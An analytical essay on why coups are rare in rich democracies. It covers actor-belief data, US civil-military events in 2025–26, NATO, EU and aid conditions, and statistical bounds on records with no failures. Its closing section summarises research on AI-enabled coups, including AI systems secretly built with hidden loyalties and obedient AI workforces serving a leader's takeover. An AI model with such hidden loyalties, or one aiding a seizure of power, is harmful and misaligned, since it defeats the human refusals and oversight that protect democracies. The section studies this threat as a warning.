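*Democratic Breakdown and Survival* (Mainwaring and Pérez-Liñán, 2013) is the broadest attempt to measure the beliefs of powerful political actors. Nineteen research assistants wrote reports covering 1,460 actors, such as presidents, parties, unions and armies, in 20 Latin American countries from 1944 to 2010. They scored each actor 0, 0.5 or 1 for commitment to democracy, and gave it another score for how radical its policy aims were. Because almost everybody claims to support democracy, they looked for evidence to the contrary, such as willingness to subvert the constitution or accept electoral fraud.

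*Democratic Breakdown and Survival in Latin America, 1945-2005* covers elected and partly elected governments that lasted a combined 644 years and broke down 26 times. About 9.3 percent fell per year up to 1977 and 0.8 percent per year afterward, which implies that only about three of the breakdowns came after 1977. Over the same decades, commitment to democracy rose and radicalism declined. The online appendix estimates what the risk after 1977 would have been if every actor had held the same views.

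| All actors committed to democracy? | All actors radical? | Yearly risk of breakdown | Expected life |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | 16.9 percent | 6 years |
| No | No | 0.9 percent | 110 years |
| Yes | Yes | 0.8 percent | 119 years |
| Yes | No | 0.04 percent | 2,631 years |

No real country matches any of these rows, and nobody should take 2,631 years literally. The important result is that commitment and moderation were both associated with a much lower risk, while income had no clear effect.

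Treisman reran the analysis without Argentina and Uruguay, which removed 86 of the 644 years and five of the 26 breakdowns. The estimated effect of commitment to democracy went from −2.70, a strong protective effect, to 0.09, which is practically zero. Income, which had shown no effect, became protective. According to the researchers' coding, the military was radical and in favor of dictatorship before all five of the breakdowns he removed, four of which were coups.

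Treisman is right that the finding doesn't apply across Latin America. But leaving out the two countries with some of the most hostile armies also removes much of the evidence that could show an effect. He concludes that democracy is at risk where the top commanders want dictatorship and radical change, which supports a narrow version of Finer's argument. This is little evidence about how politicians treat each other, the subject of most current writing on democratic norms.

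Treisman also reexamined data on public support for democracy, which bear on Finer's idea of political culture. The political scientist Christopher Claassen had combined answers to 52 survey questions about democracy and found that a fall in public support preceded a fall in the quality of democracy. Treisman found this link among less secure democracies such as Thailand and Turkey, but not among liberal democracies. Neither man tested whether public support deters coups, because both measured the quality of democracy.

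### How could anyone know what officers believe?

It is circular to infer from Britain's lack of coups that its norms of civilian control are strong, and then to use those norms to explain the lack of coups. Scoring actors from the historical record doesn't entirely avoid this circularity. The researchers treated willingness to subvert the constitution as a sign of weak commitment, but historians often know of that willingness only because a coup followed. The score for Argentina's President Juan Perón dropped sharply in 1951, the same year he ended democracy. Treisman rejected a V-Dem measure of political polarization for a related reason, because experts who know that a democracy collapsed tend to remember it as divided.

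Surveys record officers' views without the distortion of hindsight, though officers may give the answers expected of them. In a large American survey from 1998 and 1999, around half of the senior officers said the military should insist on things like an exit strategy before a war, not merely recommend them. Many of these officers wanted more than an adviser's role, though they did not want to govern. Feaver and Kohn (2021) concluded in *Civil-Military Relations in the United States* that American generals support civilian control but have thought little about how it works. Nobody has comparable surveys of armies that were about to stage coups.

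Refusals are better evidence, because an officer who refuses can lose his career or his life. Officers turned down plotters in Algiers and Spain, and two Brazilian commanders turned down their president. But a refusal alone doesn't show why the officer refused. Madrid's commander in 1981 obeyed the King's order to oppose the coup, and said he would also have obeyed an order to support it.

### The United States in 2025 and 2026

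American officers did not always accept civilian control without question. In 1783 Congress owed the army pay and pensions, and politicians who wanted a stronger central government encouraged angry officers at Newburgh, New York, to pressure it. According to ACOUP's *Collections* (2025), a history blog, the officers probably never planned a coup, but the affair was an attempt to make the army a political faction. George Washington persuaded the officers to back down.

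In February 2025 President Trump dismissed General Charles Q. Brown, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, less than halfway through his four-year term. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also removed the head of the navy and the top lawyers of the army, navy and air force, saying he did not want military lawyers to be roadblocks. Five former defense secretaries, including one who had served under Trump, called the dismissals reckless and asked Congress to hold hearings.

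In June 2025 Trump took control of California's National Guard over the governor's objection and sent about 4,000 Guard troops and 700 Marines to Los Angeles during protests against immigration raids. A federal judge ruled in September that the troops had illegally done police work, and the government appealed. Trump then tried to deploy the Guard in Portland and Chicago. On December 23 the Supreme Court refused to let the Chicago deployment go ahead while the case continued, because the government had not shown a legal basis for it. About a week later Trump said he was withdrawing the Guard from all three cities. In January 2026 he threatened to send soldiers to Minneapolis under the Insurrection Act, which lets a president use them to enforce the law.

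Scholars can read these events in opposite ways. One reading is that the norm of civilian control has held. In Feaver's theory, elected civilians have "a right to be wrong", and a president may replace generals without a good reason. The dismissed officers left quietly, and the administration accepted the Supreme Court's order. In *The State and the Soldier* (2025), a history of American civil-military relations, Kori Schake stresses that the military has never made an organized attempt to overthrow the government.

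The political scientist Risa Brooks warned in 2024 that loyalty tests for senior officers would politicize the military. Officers who learn that promotion depends on pleasing the president may obey as quietly as officers who believe in civilian control, so quiet obedience isn't evidence that the norm is intact. None of the orders of 2025 asked soldiers to keep a president in power, so they did not test the norm that matters most for a self-coup.

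Huntington and Finer both worried about soldiers who disobey civilians. In 1952 MacArthur argued that soldiers owe their loyalty to the country and its constitution, above whoever temporarily heads the executive. Finer thought this distinction was dangerous, because officers who draw it will start deciding for themselves what the nation needs. Yet the Brazilian commanders were right to draw it in 2022, since an army that simply obeyed the president would not have protected the country from a coup he led.

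American law requires soldiers to obey lawful orders and refuse clearly illegal ones. In November 2025 six Democratic members of Congress repeated this rule in a video to the troops. Trump accused them of sedition, and Hegseth tried to punish one of them, Senator Mark Kelly, a retired navy captain, but a federal judge blocked him in February 2026. The rule only helps if officers can tell which orders are illegal, and Hegseth had replaced the lawyers whose job was to advise them.

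## Did NATO, the European Union and American power prevent coups?

Most rich democracies since 1945 have been military allies of the United States, and most of those in Europe have also joined the European Union. Their officers had reason to expect opposition from abroad if they seized power, whatever they believed about civilian control. If that deterred them, scholars who attribute the rarity of coups to wealth are partly measuring the effect of American and European protection.

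### Does the effect of income depend on who dominates the world?

*Democracy, Development, and the International System* (Boix 2011) uses Polity scores for about 150 countries at ten-year intervals between 1820 and 2000. Like Acemoglu and his colleagues, Boix compares each country with itself over time. He then divides the two centuries by the kind of great powers in charge and estimates how much income mattered under each. The table shows his estimates converted to points on Polity's 21-point scale.

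| Great powers | Years | Effect of doubling income on a country's score ten years later | Effect on declines alone (positive means smaller declines) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allied monarchies put down liberal revolts across Europe | To 1848 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Democracies and autocracies ally with each other freely | 1849–1917 | +1.1 | +0.3 |
| All are democracies | 1918–1932, 1991–2000 | +2.4 | +0.8 |
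| Democracies face hostile dictatorships | 1933–1990 | +1.4 | +0.8 |

Higher incomes promoted democracy most when every great power was democratic. In the interwar years, three-quarters of countries with incomes above $3,000 (in 1996 dollars) were democracies. During the Cold War fewer than half were, because the Soviet Union occupied Eastern Europe and the United States supported many anti-communist dictators.

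But the Cold War mostly stopped rich dictatorships from becoming democratic. Income protected existing democracies about as well between 1933 and 1990 as it did when the great powers were all democracies. When Boix uses a yes-or-no measure of democracy, the protection is about a quarter weaker in the period that includes the Cold War, but that difference could be due to chance. The 1997 count of breakdowns covers only Cold War years, so a friendly world order can't be why the rich democracies in that count survived.

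Boix also looks at each country's own alliances. Outside the Cold War, allies of the United States had fewer or smaller declines in democracy than other countries, but during it they did slightly worse. Income still protects democracies about as much in this model as before. This is the most direct evidence against the idea that wealth only seems to matter because rich countries had a powerful ally.

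The poor Cold War record of American allies is less surprising given that they included not only NATO members but also most of Latin America, under a 1947 defense pact called the Rio Treaty. Of the nine breakdowns before 1990 in democracies with incomes above $3,000, seven were in Argentina, Chile, Uruguay and Greece, all American treaty allies at the time.

Boix's four kinds of world order cover only five periods, so anything else that changed in 1918, 1933 or 1991 affects his estimates. He also counts dictatorships becoming harsher as declines, and he does not separate coups from other causes of decline.

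His theory also suggests that wealth explains part of the protection that rich democracies received from the United States. He argues that a democratic superpower competing with a hostile one supports dictators in poor countries, where democracy is fragile and it fears revolution, but supports democracy in richer countries, where it expects democracy to last. His example is South Korea. In 1979 and 1980 the Americans preferred the generals because they worried about another revolution like Iran's. By 1987 the country had grown much richer, and they strongly supported democratization.

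### Military guarantees

NATO members promise to treat an armed attack on one as an attack on all. The promise does not cover an attack on a government by its own army. The preamble to the 1949 treaty mentions democracy, but the treaty has no procedure for expelling a member that stops being democratic, and Portugal, Greece and Turkey all belonged to the alliance while under dictatorships.

Junior officers overthrew Portugal's dictatorship in April 1974, beginning the country's return to democracy, and the Portuguese Communist Party entered the government. Portugal's NATO allies had shared military secrets with the dictatorship for 25 years, but they now kept nuclear secrets from Lisbon. They cared more about whether a government would side with them against the Soviet Union than about how it had come to power.

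An integrated command might still change officers' attitudes, because they spend years working with colleagues who obey elected governments. The evidence for this is thin. Maurice Challe, one of the four generals who seized Algiers in April 1961, had commanded NATO's forces in Central Europe until a few months earlier. Spain joined NATO only in 1982, yet most of its commanders obeyed the King when he opposed the coup attempt of February 1981.

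NATO may have helped less directly, by giving armies a foreign enemy to prepare for. Stepan's work suggests that this matters, since Latin American officers who trained to fight internal enemies were more likely to seize power. Supporters of Spanish membership hoped it would turn the army's attention outward. But Greek and Turkish officers also had the Soviet Union to prepare for, and they still intervened in politics.

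### Conditions for joining the European Union

The European Economic Community, which later became the EU, was stricter than NATO about democracy. In January 1962 a report to its parliamentary assembly concluded that only democracies could join. Franco's Spain asked for association talks the next month but got only a trade agreement, in 1970. Greece already had an association agreement when the colonels took over in 1967, and the Community withheld the rest of a promised loan.

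These measures did not bring down either dictatorship. The prospect of membership probably did more after the dictatorships had ended. Greece applied in 1975, less than a year after the junta fell, and joined in 1981. Spain applied in July 1977, six weeks after its first free election, and joined with Portugal in 1986. Businesses in all three countries wanted access to European markets, and a coup would have ended the negotiations. By contrast, business groups in Chile and Argentina had supported army intervention.

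Spain was a candidate for the European Community when plotters attempted a coup on February 23, 1981, but nobody knows how much that mattered that night. Accounts focus on the King's orders and the commanders' doubts about General Alfonso Armada, with little sign that anyone was thinking about the Community. Turkey's association agreement with the Community dated from 1963, and its generals still took power in 1980, but Turkey had no near prospect of joining then. After it became a candidate in 1999, the prospect of membership helped civilians reduce the army's legal powers.

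No EU member has lost its democracy to a coup. The closest call was in France, a founding member of the European Economic Community. The Community's founding treaty took effect on January 1, 1958, and by June the French army had forced out the government. The record is also weak evidence that membership prevents coups, because the EU admits only countries that are already stable democracies, and these might have avoided coups without joining.

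The EU's conditions become much weaker once a country has joined, as Hungary shows. EU treaties allow members to suspend a government's voting rights for serious breaches of democratic values, but only if all the other governments agree that the breach exists. The European Parliament started this procedure against Hungary in 2018. Poland faced the same procedure, and the two governments promised to protect each other. In December 2022 member governments froze about €6.3 billion in funds for Hungary. A year later the European Commission released about €10 billion in other funds for Hungary, just before a summit at which the EU needed its cooperation on Ukraine.

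Other EU members would find it much easier to condemn soldiers who closed a parliament than a government that bent election rules over ten years. The EU's conditions may therefore deter coups better than they deter incumbent takeovers, which would fit the European record since 2000. The wealth or age of the member democracies could explain that record equally well.

### American pressure in both directions

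The United States has encouraged some coups and opposed others, sometimes in the same country. When President Ferdinand Marcos of the Philippines declared martial law in 1972 to stay in power, the Nixon administration accepted it and continued American aid. In December 1989, when rebel soldiers tried to overthrow his elected successor, Corazon Aquino, President George H. W. Bush sent fighter jets over their air bases to keep their planes on the ground, and the revolt failed. In Brazil in 1964, the Johnson administration sent ships with fuel and arms to help the plotters, but the coup succeeded before they arrived.

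All of these countries were poor at the time, and outside help often matters more where the army is divided and the government is weak. The cases above the income threshold show much less American influence. On the night of the 1981 coup attempt in Spain, Secretary of State Alexander Haig called it an internal Spanish matter, and the coup failed without American opposition. In December 2024, South Korea's President Yoon declared martial law without warning Washington, although the United States had about 28,500 troops in the country. The National Assembly voted the decree down within three hours, before American diplomats could have had much effect.

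Brazil is the best recent case where American pressure may have mattered. In 2022 officials in the Biden administration repeatedly told Brazilian officers and politicians to respect the election result. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin made the point to the region's defense ministers in Brasília that July. The army and air force commanders refused Bolsonaro's plan that December, but their testimony doesn't show how much the warnings influenced them.

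The United States later reversed its position and put pressure on Brazil on Bolsonaro's behalf. In July 2025 President Trump announced a 50 percent tariff on Brazilian goods, citing Bolsonaro's trial, and his administration imposed sanctions on Justice Moraes. The Supreme Court convicted Bolsonaro two months later, and the sanctions on Moraes ended in December. Brazil, a large and fairly rich democracy, withstood this pressure, which makes it less likely that American disapproval alone stopped Bolsonaro's attempt to stay in power in 2022.

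### Aid and elections after 1991

Foreign pressure has the clearest effect on coups in countries that depend on aid. In *A coup for democracy?*, Goemans (2014) summarizes his study with Nikolay Marinov and reports that most successful coup leaders before 1991 stayed in power for a long time. After 1991, competitive elections followed most coups, and the countries that depended most on Western aid were the first to hold them.

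Their explanation starts with the collapse of the Soviet Union, when plotters lost a source of money that did not depend on holding elections. The EU, and later the United States, began to withhold aid after a coup unless the country voted promptly. A junta that needed the money to pay its soldiers had to comply. In Niger, General Salou Djibo took power in 2010 and held elections after securing immunity for himself and his fellow plotters.

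The requirement to hold an election after a coup also changes who attempts one. Suppose that voters and politicians disagree only about how much to tax, that the typical voter wants a rate of 30 percent, and that the ruler has set it at 40. An officer who wants 50 percent would gain from a coup if he could keep power. If he must hold an election, the winner will set the rate at about 30, which is further from what he wants than 40, so he does better to leave the ruler in place. An officer who wants 25 percent still gains, because 30 is closer to what he wants than 40.

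By this logic, the requirement should protect elected governments best, because their policies are usually close to what the typical voter wants. Marinov and Goemans find that the number of coups fell sharply after 1992. But other changes happened at the same time, including the end of superpower support for rival factions, so the timing alone can't prove their case.

The United States has its own rule, described in the Congressional Research Service's *Coup-Related Restrictions in U.S. Foreign Aid Appropriations* (2025). Section 7008 of the yearly foreign aid act bars most direct aid to a government if the military played a decisive role in removing a "duly elected" leader. The ban ends when a democratically elected government takes office. Administrations have avoided the ban in several ways. In 2009 the State Department called the removal of Honduras's president a coup but not a "military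 coup", and in 2013 it declined to decide whether Egypt's army had carried out one. Since 2023 the secretary of state has also been able to waive the ban for particular programs.

Thailand, a richer country, could manage without American aid. The United States cut off aid after the 2014 coup and restored it after the 2019 election, which left the coup's leader, Prayut, in office as prime minister. The US law restricting aid after coups also doesn't cover a president who closes his own legislature, since nobody has deposed him.

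Rich democracies receive little or no aid, so aid conditions can't explain why they have rarely fallen to coups. Those conditions offer a reason why poorer democracies became somewhat safer after the Cold War.

### Rich democracies without a protector

Five countries outside NATO, namely Switzerland, Sweden, Finland, Austria and Ireland, were rich democracies by 1990, and none of them had a coup. Only Ireland belonged to the European Community. Finland had even signed a treaty with the Soviet Union in 1948 that obliged it to fight if Germany attacked through its territory.

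This is a small sample. By the Maddison income figures, the five countries together spent very roughly 130 years above the Argentine threshold before 1991. If they had been as fragile as democracies with incomes between $4,001 and $6,000, which fell 3 times in 220 years, the chance of seeing no breakdown in 130 years would still be about one in six. Some of the five also benefited indirectly from NATO. Sweden cooperated with it secretly, and Switzerland was almost surrounded by its members. That may have protected both countries from invasion, but no foreign government had promised to defend any of the five against its own officers.

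The countries above or near the threshold that did have protectors also give the theory little support. Thailand was an American treaty ally when its army took power in 2006 and 2014, and Turkey was in NATO when some of its officers rebelled in 2016. The United States, the most powerful democracy and the one with the longest record, has never had a protector.

### American policy in 2026

The United States has become friendlier to military governments. According to Fakti's *US seeks new influence in the Sahel after military withdrawal*, a senior State Department official visited Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger earlier in 2026 to rebuild relations with their juntas. Niger's junta had ended its military agreement with the United States after the 2023 coup, and about 1,000 American troops had left by September 2024. Russia now supplies soldiers to the region's juntas. The Trump administration has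 also closed USAID, which ran much of American development aid.

Analysts disagree about how much military help the United States should offer. Nossiter and Yochai (2026), in *Could the United States Make a Difference in Mali?*, propose limited help, such as training soldiers to defuse bombs, which could later grow into aid under a waiver. Thurston, in *It's Not the Right Time for the U.S. to Restart "Security Cooperation"*, objects that similar programs achieved little in the past. He adds that foreign aid shifts the balance of power inside the army that receives it.

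If Marinov and Goemans are right, these changes should make coups more likely in poor countries, because a junta that can get money and weapons without holding an election has less to fear. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Coups and Other Irregular Leadership Changes* (2026) similarly argues that the old American methods work less well now that China and Russia offer alternatives. But the recent coups in Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger all happened before 2025, while the United States was still cutting off aid after coups, so the new American policy can't have caused them.

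The change in Europe has been slower. Scripps News' *Hegseth's Brussels broadside* (2026) reports that Defense Secretary Hegseth began a six-month review of American forces there in June 2026. *De ce Pentagonul pune frână retragerii trupelor americane din Europa?*, in the Romanian newspaper Gândul, reports that in early December the administration postponed its withdrawal plan for the second time, and that Trump had assured Poland's president that he would honor NATO's promise of collective defense. The Greek, Turkish and Portuguese cases give little reason to expect a large withdrawal to raise the risk of coups in Europe, as it should if American troops had been keeping European officers loyal. The EU's conditions for membership would also still apply.

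Boix's friendly world order depends on the leading power being a democracy that prefers other countries to be democracies. If the United States stopped being a democracy, his categories would place the world closer to the years before 1848, when he finds that income gave democracies no protection. That finding is nearly useless as a forecast, because hardly any democracies existed then.

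## How much can a record without a successful coup prove?

Przeworski and Limongi counted 736 years of democracy above the income threshold between 1950 and 1990, with no breakdowns. That is enough to show that rich democracies were far safer than poor ones in those decades, but not how small the remaining risk was, because there would most likely have been no breakdowns in 736 years whether the yearly risk was 1 in 2,000 or 1 in a million.

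### From zero failures to a probability

The following calculation uses Przeworski and Limongi's count of 736 years without a failure, but it is not theirs. If every rich democracy had the same yearly risk *p*, the chance of seeing no failure in 736 years would be (1 − *p*)^736. That chance is 5 percent when *p* is 1 − 0.05^(1/736), or about 0.41 percent a year. With any higher risk, the chance of seeing no failure would be below 5 percent, so statisticians call 0.41 percent the 95 percent upper bound.

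The upper bound is pessimistic, and an estimate of zero is too optimistic. Two standard rules give estimates in between by adding imaginary observations to the real ones. Laplace's rule adds one year with a successful coup and one without, which gives 1/738, or 0.14 percent a year. The Jeffreys prior adds half of each, which gives 0.5/737, or 0.07 percent. The first estimate is about twice the second, and nothing in the record shows which rule to use.

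A country at the upper bound has a risk of 1 − 0.9959^10, or about 4 percent, of a successful coup over ten years. Across forty such countries, or 400 country-years, the chance of at least one is about 80 percent. The other two rules treat the true rate as uncertain, so their forecasts average over its possible values. Under Laplace's rule, the chance of *n* more country-years without a successful coup is 737/(737 + *n*). Under the Jeffreys prior, it is roughly the square root of that.

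| Method | Yearly risk | One country, ten years | At least one of 40 countries, ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 percent upper bound | 0.41 percent | 4.0 percent | 80 percent |
| Laplace's rule | 0.14 percent | 1.3 percent | 35 percent |
| Jeffreys prior | 0.07 percent | 0.7 percent | 20 percent |

By all of these methods, a breakdown in any particular rich country within a decade is unlikely, but the chance of at least one among forty such countries is not very low, even in the row with the lowest estimate.

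The rich democracies' clean record might also have been luck. Democracies with incomes between $4,001 and $6,000 fell three times in a combined 220 years, or about 1.4 percent a year. At that rate, the chance of 736 combined years without a failure would be less than 1 in 20,000. But two of the three failures were in Argentina. Without Argentina, the rate drops to about 0.5 percent a year, and the chance of a clean record rises to about 1 in 40. The evidence that something protected the rich democracies is still good, though much of its apparent strength comes from a single, unusually unstable country in the lower income band.

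### Why the true uncertainty is wider

The formula treats each year as an independent test, but Switzerland in 1971 and Switzerland in 1972 are hardly independent. The 736 years came from 32 democracies. If each country counts as one test instead, the upper bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/32), or about 9 percent per country over the whole period. The countries averaged 23 years each, so this is the same 0.41 percent a year. The interpretation changes, though, because the 9 percent could describe a small risk that every country shared or a few fragile countries among many safe ones.

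Most of the countries were American allies, and nearly all lived through the same postwar boom, so their histories weren't independent either. Nobody knows how many unrelated histories the 32 are equivalent to, but if they carry only as much information as ten, the bound rises to 26 percent per country, or about 1.3 percent a year.

Przeworski and Limongi also set their threshold at the income of the richest democracy that had broken down, which guaranteed that they would find no breakdowns above it. A threshold of $6,000 chosen in advance would have given one breakdown in 740 years, for an upper bound of 0.64 percent, and one of $7,000 would have given none in 619 years, for a bound of 0.48 percent. These corrections are modest. The larger problem is that a later breakdown in a richer democracy could end the perfect record above the threshold.

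If the next breakdown is as likely as any of the 39 old ones to be the one at the highest income, it has only a 1 in 40 chance of setting a record. But Polity's coders recorded 22 more between 2000 and 2018, and on the same assumption there was a 36 percent chance that the one at the highest income of all 61 would be among them. The real chance was higher, because incomes rose almost everywhere. So the later breakdowns above the line, such as Turkey's, should not have been very surprising.

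The same thing has happened to newer ceilings. In an article for Good Authority, Treisman wrote that no democracy had failed with an income above $22,000 per person. His 2021 draft puts the ceiling at about $26,000, because Hungary had since lost its democratic rating. The narrower claim that no democracy both clearly rich and more than twenty years old has fallen to a coup has the same weakness. There are independent reasons to think age matters, but the age condition also helps to exclude Thailand and the Maldives.

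Borderline cases such as France in 1958 and Thailand in 2014 add a little more doubt, because revised price data could move either country across the income threshold.

### Treisman's estimates

A count of zero uses only one fact about each country, which side of the line it is on. Treisman uses more information by fitting survival models, which estimate a democracy's hazard from its characteristics. He assumes that the hazard rises or falls smoothly with the democracy's age. His models include the country's income, growth, years of democracy, past breakdowns, previous democracy score and whether it has a president. They also include how democratic its neighbors are, whether the Cold War is over, and how fast democracies are growing compared with dictatorships. Larger versions add inequality, state capacity and oil income.

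In Treisman's main Polity version, which covers 3,656 country-years, a 2.7-fold rise in income is associated with a 46 percent lower hazard of breakdown, and each extra percentage point of growth with an 8 percent lower hazard. A past breakdown is associated with a hazard more than four times as high. Treisman aimed to forecast breakdowns, not to prove what causes them.

He checked the forecasts by fitting the models to earlier data and predicting later years. They scored between 0.84 and 1.0 on a standard measure of how well a model ranks cases by risk, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Of the seven electoral democracies that V-Dem recorded as failing in 2019 and 2020, four were among the 20 he had ranked as most at risk. A rival machine-learning forecast with about 450 variables identified three.

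Ranking democracies by their risk of failure is easier than predicting how many will fail. Using only income and state capacity, Treisman predicted that 22 democracies would fail between 2000 and 2018, exactly the number Polity recorded. But he predicted 19 on V-Dem's measure, which recorded 40. Adding more variables raised that prediction to 46.

His 2021 draft gives four hazards for the United States, using the latest data he had for each measure. The last column extends them to ten years.

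| What counts as a breakdown | Yearly hazard | Roughly | Over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling below 6 on Polity | .0004 | 1 in 2,500 | 0.4 percent |
| V-Dem no longer rates it a democracy | .0007 | 1 in 1,400 | 0.7 percent |
| Losing Freedom House's "free" label | .006 | 1 in 170 | 6 percent |
| Failing the Lexical Index's test | .0000002 | 1 in 5 million | almost nothing |

These hazards cover every kind of breakdown, not only coups. In the version published in 2023, Treisman again calls the American probability "extremely low."

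Treisman estimates, using the Polity measure, that Germany's democracy in 1932 was 115 times likelier to fail than America's in 2018, and Chile's in 1972 was 234 times likelier. The US economy would have to shrink by about 62 percent in a year to raise the country's hazard to Chile's level. No democracy has failed with an estimated hazard as low as America's. The lowest hazard among those that failed was Greece's in 1949, at .0021.

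Small changes to the model change the comparisons a good deal. Without the variables that made no clear difference, Germany's hazard is 62 times the American one and Chile's is 154 times. In the main version, Chile's hazard in 1972 was only 0.11, so someone using the model that year would have given Chilean democracy an 89 percent chance of surviving the next year. A democracy in serious trouble can therefore look fairly safe in these figures, which don't account for truck strikes or which general commands the army.

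Treisman warns against taking the exact numbers too seriously and says a forecast of this kind only holds if past patterns continue. He notes that income doesn't explain the breakdowns in Russia and Malaysia, and that Turkey's remains an anomaly even with state capacity included. Polity's coders moved the United States below their threshold for democracy in 2020, and he had put the odds of that at about 1 in 2,500. He gives good reasons for thinking the coders were wrong, but someone less sure of his model would take the downgrade as some evidence against it.

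### Where the critics disagree

Przeworski's model used America's income and the 23 times the presidency had changed parties, and it gave a risk of 1 in 1.8 million country-years. That is lower than Treisman's figures on every measure except the Lexical Index. In a diary entry from February 2025, Przeworski (2025) called the risk "zero" but distrusted the estimate, adding that neither his theories nor his statistics equipped him to understand what was happening in Washington.

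He was right to distrust the number. Brownlee and Miao's century of data contains only 5,563 years of democracy, so nobody can check a rate of 1 in 1.8 million against experience. The rate comes from extending a curve far past the last failure. If there is a 1 percent chance that the model is badly wrong about the United States and that the risk is really 0.4 percent a year, that possibility alone adds an annual risk of 1 in 25,000, about 70 times the model's figure. For very safe countries, nearly all the risk comes from the chance that the model is wrong.

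In *Democracy's Troubles Should Be No Surprise* (2026), the political scientist Sheri Berman argues that the postwar theorists thought wealth protected democracy only because it produced a large middle class, social mobility, and political divisions that cut across each other, so that opponents on one question were allies on another. She believes these conditions have weakened in rich countries, above all in the United States. If so, an income of $55,000 no longer indicates what it did in 1970, and a model fitted to the older data will be overconfident. *Democratic Resilience in the United States* cites American wealth as reassuring but also warns against expecting the link between development and democratic survival to stay as strong as it was.

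Berman's argument is plausible but hard to test with the available cases. Treisman found no sign that inequality raised the risk of breakdown, though measures of inequality are poor and cover fewer countries. He also had no reliable measure of social polarization.

Experts who watch current events are far more worried than the models imply. Scholars surveyed in September 2025 for Bright Line Watch's *Violence, redistricting, and democratic norms in Trump's America* (2025) rated American democracy closer to a mixed or illiberal democracy than to a full one. *American Democracy is in Danger, but Not Dead*, an essay from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), reports that scholars even disagree about whether complete collapse is more likely than not, though it argues that survival is more likely.

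The two sides partly answer different questions. The 1 in 2,500 hazard is an estimate for a country with America's income and history, before considering what its president is doing. Evidence that is 100 times more likely to appear in a democracy about to fall than in one that isn't would raise it to about 4 percent. Their disagreement is about how strong the present evidence is, and a long record without a successful coup can't settle that.

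Both men have since become more cautious about the United States. Przeworski sees no worldwide crisis of democracy, but he told Selcuk Gultasli, in *Professor Przeworski*, that in America it is "truly in danger." Treisman told the same interviewer, in Gultasli's *Trump's Push for Executive Aggrandizement Puts Democratic Resilience to the Test*, that "we have to reserve judgment." He said people wrongly announced the end of democracy in every earlier downturn, but no indicator can distinguish a temporary dip from a lasting change while it is happening.

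### What should one count?

The answer also depends on the reference class, and the record of zero successful coups helps least in choosing one. *Economic Inequality Threatens Democracy*, published by the American Federation of Teachers, points out that scholars were studying an era of coups when they learned that old, wealthy democracies were the safest. Elected leaders who erode democracy from within pose a different threat.

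Przeworski's later work covers about 1,000 years of democracy above the threshold up to 1999. If an average of 50 democracies were above it in each of the next 25 years, that adds another 1,250. The true number depends on the measures of democracy and income, but this estimate is unlikely to be far off.

| What one counts above the threshold, 1950–2024 | Cases | Yearly rate | Expected in 40 countries over ten years |
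|---|---|---|---|
| Successful coups | 0 to 2 (Thailand and the Maldives are disputed) | 0 to 0.09 percent | 0 to 0.4 |
| Breakdowns of any kind | 2 to 5 (Turkey and Venezuela; perhaps Hungary, Thailand and the Maldives) | 0.09 to 0.22 percent | 0.4 to 0.9 |
| Attempted coups and self-coups, including failures | About 9 | 0.4 percent | 1.6 |

The nine attempts were in Spain in 1981, Thailand in 2014, Turkey in 2016, the United States in 2020–21, Brazil in 2022 and South Korea in 2024, plus three military revolts in Venezuela. Hugo Chávez led the first revolt in February 1992, other officers tried again that November, and a third group briefly removed him in 2002. Venezuela's income was close to the line in those years, so a stricter count would exclude its three revolts and leave six attempts. A systematic search would probably find others. The 1961 attempt in France is not included because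 the country's income was about 5 percent below the line.

Even the list of breakdowns can shrink later, because the rule that Przeworski and Limongi used counts a country as having been a democracy all along if its government loses an election and leaves office. Przeworski told Gultasli that governments which weaken democracy still lose elections, and gave Hungary as the most recent example.

All five breakdowns in the table happened after 2000. If the yearly risk had been constant since 1950, the chance of this would be about 1 in 20. That is weak evidence that the danger from incumbents has grown, and a reason to adjust the Cold War rate before applying it to the present.

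Disasters at nuclear plants and similar systems are rare, so safety engineers also study near misses. Abels applies that method to democracies that nearly lost their freedom but recovered, and finds that the trouble often starts when leaders break norms to test the limits of their power.

Near misses also let us split the risk of a successful coup into the chance of an attempt and the chance that it succeeds. Seven of the nine attempts took place in democracies more than twenty years old, and all seven failed. Seven failures in a row are compatible with a success rate as high as 35 percent, and Laplace's rule gives an estimate of 11 percent. Old, rich democracies have avoided successful coups mainly because few people have tried to overthrow them. The evidence that they would defeat the next serious attempt is much weaker.

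## Is the record a useful prior for an AI-enabled seizure of power in the United States or Europe?

The record of wealthy democracies gives a low prior for any seizure of power, meaning a low starting probability before weighing the evidence in a particular case. But in their near misses, whoever tried to take or keep power needed soldiers, officials or judges to go along, and too few did. In an AI-enabled coup, a small group would seize power by using advanced AI for work that once needed many willing people. If AI could do that work, the need for cooperation would be a weaker safeguard than it was in the cases on record.

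### The argument that AI changes the odds

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make this case in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by Forethought, a research institute that studies how the world might handle very advanced AI. They accept that military coups are rare in mature democracies, and they write that this is because soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same. They think AI could remove that protection once it outperforms the best human experts in areas such as weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking.

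Their main worry is a workforce of AI systems that obey one leader. A president or general now depends on thousands of people who can refuse, stall or talk to a reporter. They also worry about AI systems with hidden loyalties, which appear to serve the government that bought them but work for somebody else. And a few people might keep the most capable systems to themselves and gain an advantage in planning, propaganda and cyberattacks that no opponent could match.

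Davidson and his coauthors think the people most likely to try to seize power with AI are the heads of leading AI projects, heads of state and senior military officers. Company heads are best placed to build hidden loyalties into AI systems because they control how the systems are trained. A head of state could act more openly, by insisting as commander in chief that military machines follow his orders. Davidson calls such a self-coup or incumbent takeover an "executive coup".

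All of this requires AI far beyond the systems of April 2025, as Forethought says repeatedly. Obedient workforces and hidden loyalties also matter only if governments and armies give AI important jobs. AI has advanced a great deal since April 2025, most visibly in hacking. In spring 2026 the American company Anthropic decided that its model Claude Mythos was too dangerous for general release, and gave it to selected partners, including Apple and JPMorgan Chase, so that they could fix weaknesses in their own systems first. The decision was cautious, but it also meant that one private company chose who could use the model.

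Other writers have made similar arguments. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), published the same month as the Forethought report, describes a scenario in which a company executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted access to a new system that nobody outside the company has seen. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that foreign enemies might also take over an automated army, but Forethought published that paper too, so it is hardly independent support.

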